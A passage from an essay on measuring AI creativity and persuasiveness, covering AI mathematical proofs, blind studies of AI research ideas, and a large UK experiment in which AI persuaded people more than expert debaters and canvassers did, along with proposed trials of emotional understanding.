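Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematical temperaments, from people who want understanding and use problems to get it, to people who want to solve problems and use understanding to do so. For the problem-solvers, a new proof of a hard theorem is itself the achievement. Gowers thinks it is good that mathematics has had both kinds of people, and he doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers that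 their attitude is wrong.

Experts have also said that some AI proofs contain good ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts called the unit distance argument "clever" and "elegant", and that it would probably have appeared in a top journal if people had produced it alone. Mathematicians would normally call such work creative.

In a defense of AI mathematics, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that if machines with enough computing power can solve celebrated problems, we will have discovered that those problems never required exceptional human ingenuity (*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). If so, solving them is also weaker evidence of ingenuity in a machine, which makes them less useful as a test of creativity.

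The proofs still count as creative under the standard definition, which ignores how a product was made. Whether a proof is *highly* creative depends on its idea, and Lean does not assess how creative that idea is.

### Grading a solution

The easiest grade to calculate is the number of years a problem stayed open, which is 35 for local smoothing and 80 for unit distance. But a problem may stay open because nobody has time for it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes proving a weaker version of a theorem in 2016 and always intending to return to the full one, but an OpenAI model proved it first. The decade that the problem was open reflects Yuen's other commitments as well as its difficulty.

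The number of serious attempts would be more informative. But even if 20 capable teams tried a problem independently and all failed, up to 14% of such teams could still be able to solve it, by the method used earlier for human samples. Mathematicians also rarely publish their failures, so the count is unreliable, and later teams avoid approaches known to fail, so the attempts can't be assumed to be independent. Kalai's 2010 collaboration is unusually useful because its attempts are public.

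Cost per solution helps show whether a system relied on brute-force search. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000, or $200 each, which is cheap enough to make brute force an unlikely explanation. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the company attempted. If it spent $200 on each of 1,000 problems and solved ten, the true cost per solution would be $20,000. A laboratory could settle this by publishing its list of target problems and its budget before it starts.

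Forecasts would give a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on how busy people were. One of those ten results concerns how many points are needed to force a one-colour triangle when every pair is joined by a line in one of $k$ colours. Gowers writes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime. If many experts recorded in advance when they expected each problem to be solved without AI, a system's successes could be ranked by how much earlier they came than forecast.

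Experts can also rate the idea itself. Yuen found that the AI proof starts where the 2016 paper left off and gets past its limitations with tricks that operator theorists and functional analysts probably knew between them. This describes skilful combination, which is a respectable form of creativity. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in the *Nature* article *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. The autumn proofs need a new assessment, ideally from experts who read human and AI proofs in the same format without knowing which is which. Using ratings makes weak judges a problem again, but a smaller one, because the judges already know that the proof works.

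The medallists' objection could also become a test. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", equal to the credit traditionally given for new proofs. Researchers could measure how well an explanation conveys understanding by giving one group of graduate students an AI's explanation of a proof and another group an expert's, then counting how many in each group solve a related problem that neither text mentions.

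### Research ideas before and after execution

In most of science, no program can check whether an idea is good, so researchers have to carry it out to learn that. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested AI-generated research ideas in two stages. In the first, published in 2024 as *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them blind. The reviewers rated ideas from a language model 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and ideas from experts 4.84.

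For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea, 24 from the model and 19 from experts. Each researcher spent over 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

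Even the novelty ratings changed, which makes it hard to treat a first rating of novelty as a measurement. Reviewers of the finished papers could see what each proposal amounted to. An idea can sound new partly because it is vague about a step that turns out to be ordinary or impossible.

With only 43 projects, it is uncertain whether the people or the model ranked higher in the end, and the model is from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The lesson about method should stay relevant for longer. Nearly all the creativity tests described so far stop at the first stage, when someone reads the idea and rates it. The second stage took more than 4,300 hours of expert work. AI agents could now do much of that work, but a study that used them would have to make sure that they didn't carry out AI ideas better than human ones.

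### The contest between AI and expert persuaders

Persuasion contests are the closest thing researchers have run to an outcome test of skill with people. Persuaders try to change someone's mind, and researchers measure how far it moved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford and was first released in June.

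In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a person or an AI, without being told which. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference from a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included people who had finished in roughly the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the effects in points.

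| Persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The highest estimated effect for any individual debater was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. But each debater had only about 18 conversations before coaching, so the statistical model pulls individual estimates strongly towards the group average. This could mask an exceptional persuader.

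In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was 3.2 times as large, compared with nearly three times in the June version of the study. This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects, 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), is more precise.

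This is strong evidence that AI is better than these experts at persuading strangers by text. Debate champions won their contests in front of judges, and canvassers are probably more used to talking than typing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

### Reading people or supplying facts

The evidence here favours the explanation that the AI won by producing more arguments than people could answer, rather than by working out what worried them. The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6.

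The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between people and AI. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number of claims.

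Another result casts doubt on scoring emotional understanding by asking people how understood they felt. Participants rated the unrestricted AI 6.8 points higher on this question than the slowed-down one. The same models wrote both sets of messages, so their ability to read people was presumably the same. Either the unrestricted models had more room to show that ability, or people took a long reply as a sign of attention.

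None of this proves that the AI read people badly, because the researchers had instructed it to persuade by providing information and it had little reason to do anything else. Digital Watch's *AI outperforms humans in debate persuasiveness* describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 persuaded better than its human opponents in 64% of cases when it could use personal details such as age, gender and politics. But the model was given those details and didn't have to infer them. Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* reports that Hackenburg's previous study, which had nearly 77,000 participants, found that developers can train very small models to be as persuasive as huge ones. This suggests that persuasion of this kind probably doesn't require exceptional emotional understanding.

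A control could separate the two explanations by keeping the available facts the same and varying only how the AI chooses among them. Researchers would prepare 200 short messages on each topic. In one group, the AI would read each participant's replies and pick the six messages most likely to persuade that person. In a second group, participants would get six messages that the AI had picked for someone else with the same starting opinion. Everyone would receive the same amount of text at the same speed, so any difference in persuasion would come from the AI's reading of the person. Debaters could pick from the same 200 messages, which would put them on equal terms with the AI. Detecting a two-point benefit would take about 1,700 conversations in each group, judging by the margins in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

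### Outcomes closer to emotional understanding

Changing someone's view of a policy takes little insight into their feelings, but relieving their distress takes more, especially if the relief has to last. In the persuasion study, the researchers contacted participants again in September, mostly about ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months. Someone who feels better for an evening after talking to a chatbot may likewise be no better off a month later.

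A trial could assign people with ordinary troubles, such as a quarrel or a lost job, to talk to the system, to an experienced counsellor or to nobody. The last group is necessary because most people feel better after a month anyway. Participants would complete the same distress questionnaire before the conversation, a day later and a month later.

Even lasting relief could have come from warmth, practical advice or the chance to write things down. Swapping can isolate understanding here too. After each conversation, the system would write a plan for that person, for example to call his sister before the weekend and not mention the money. Half the participants would get their own plan, and half would get one written for someone else with a similar problem. If both work equally well, the system gives good general advice but hasn't worked out what would help this person in particular.

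Such effects are usually small. Detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations when people get the right plan would take about 390 people in each group. Showing that the system's benefit exceeds the counsellors' by the same amount would take about 780 in each of four groups, or over 3,100 in all. The persuasion study used more than twice as many people, but here each person would have to stay in the trial for a month, and the counsellors would have to see more than 1,500 of them.

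Distress is also an incomplete measure of whether someone is better off. A socially anxious man may feel much calmer after a chatbot helps him decline every invitation. The researchers should therefore ask both him and his friends how often they have seen each other that month.
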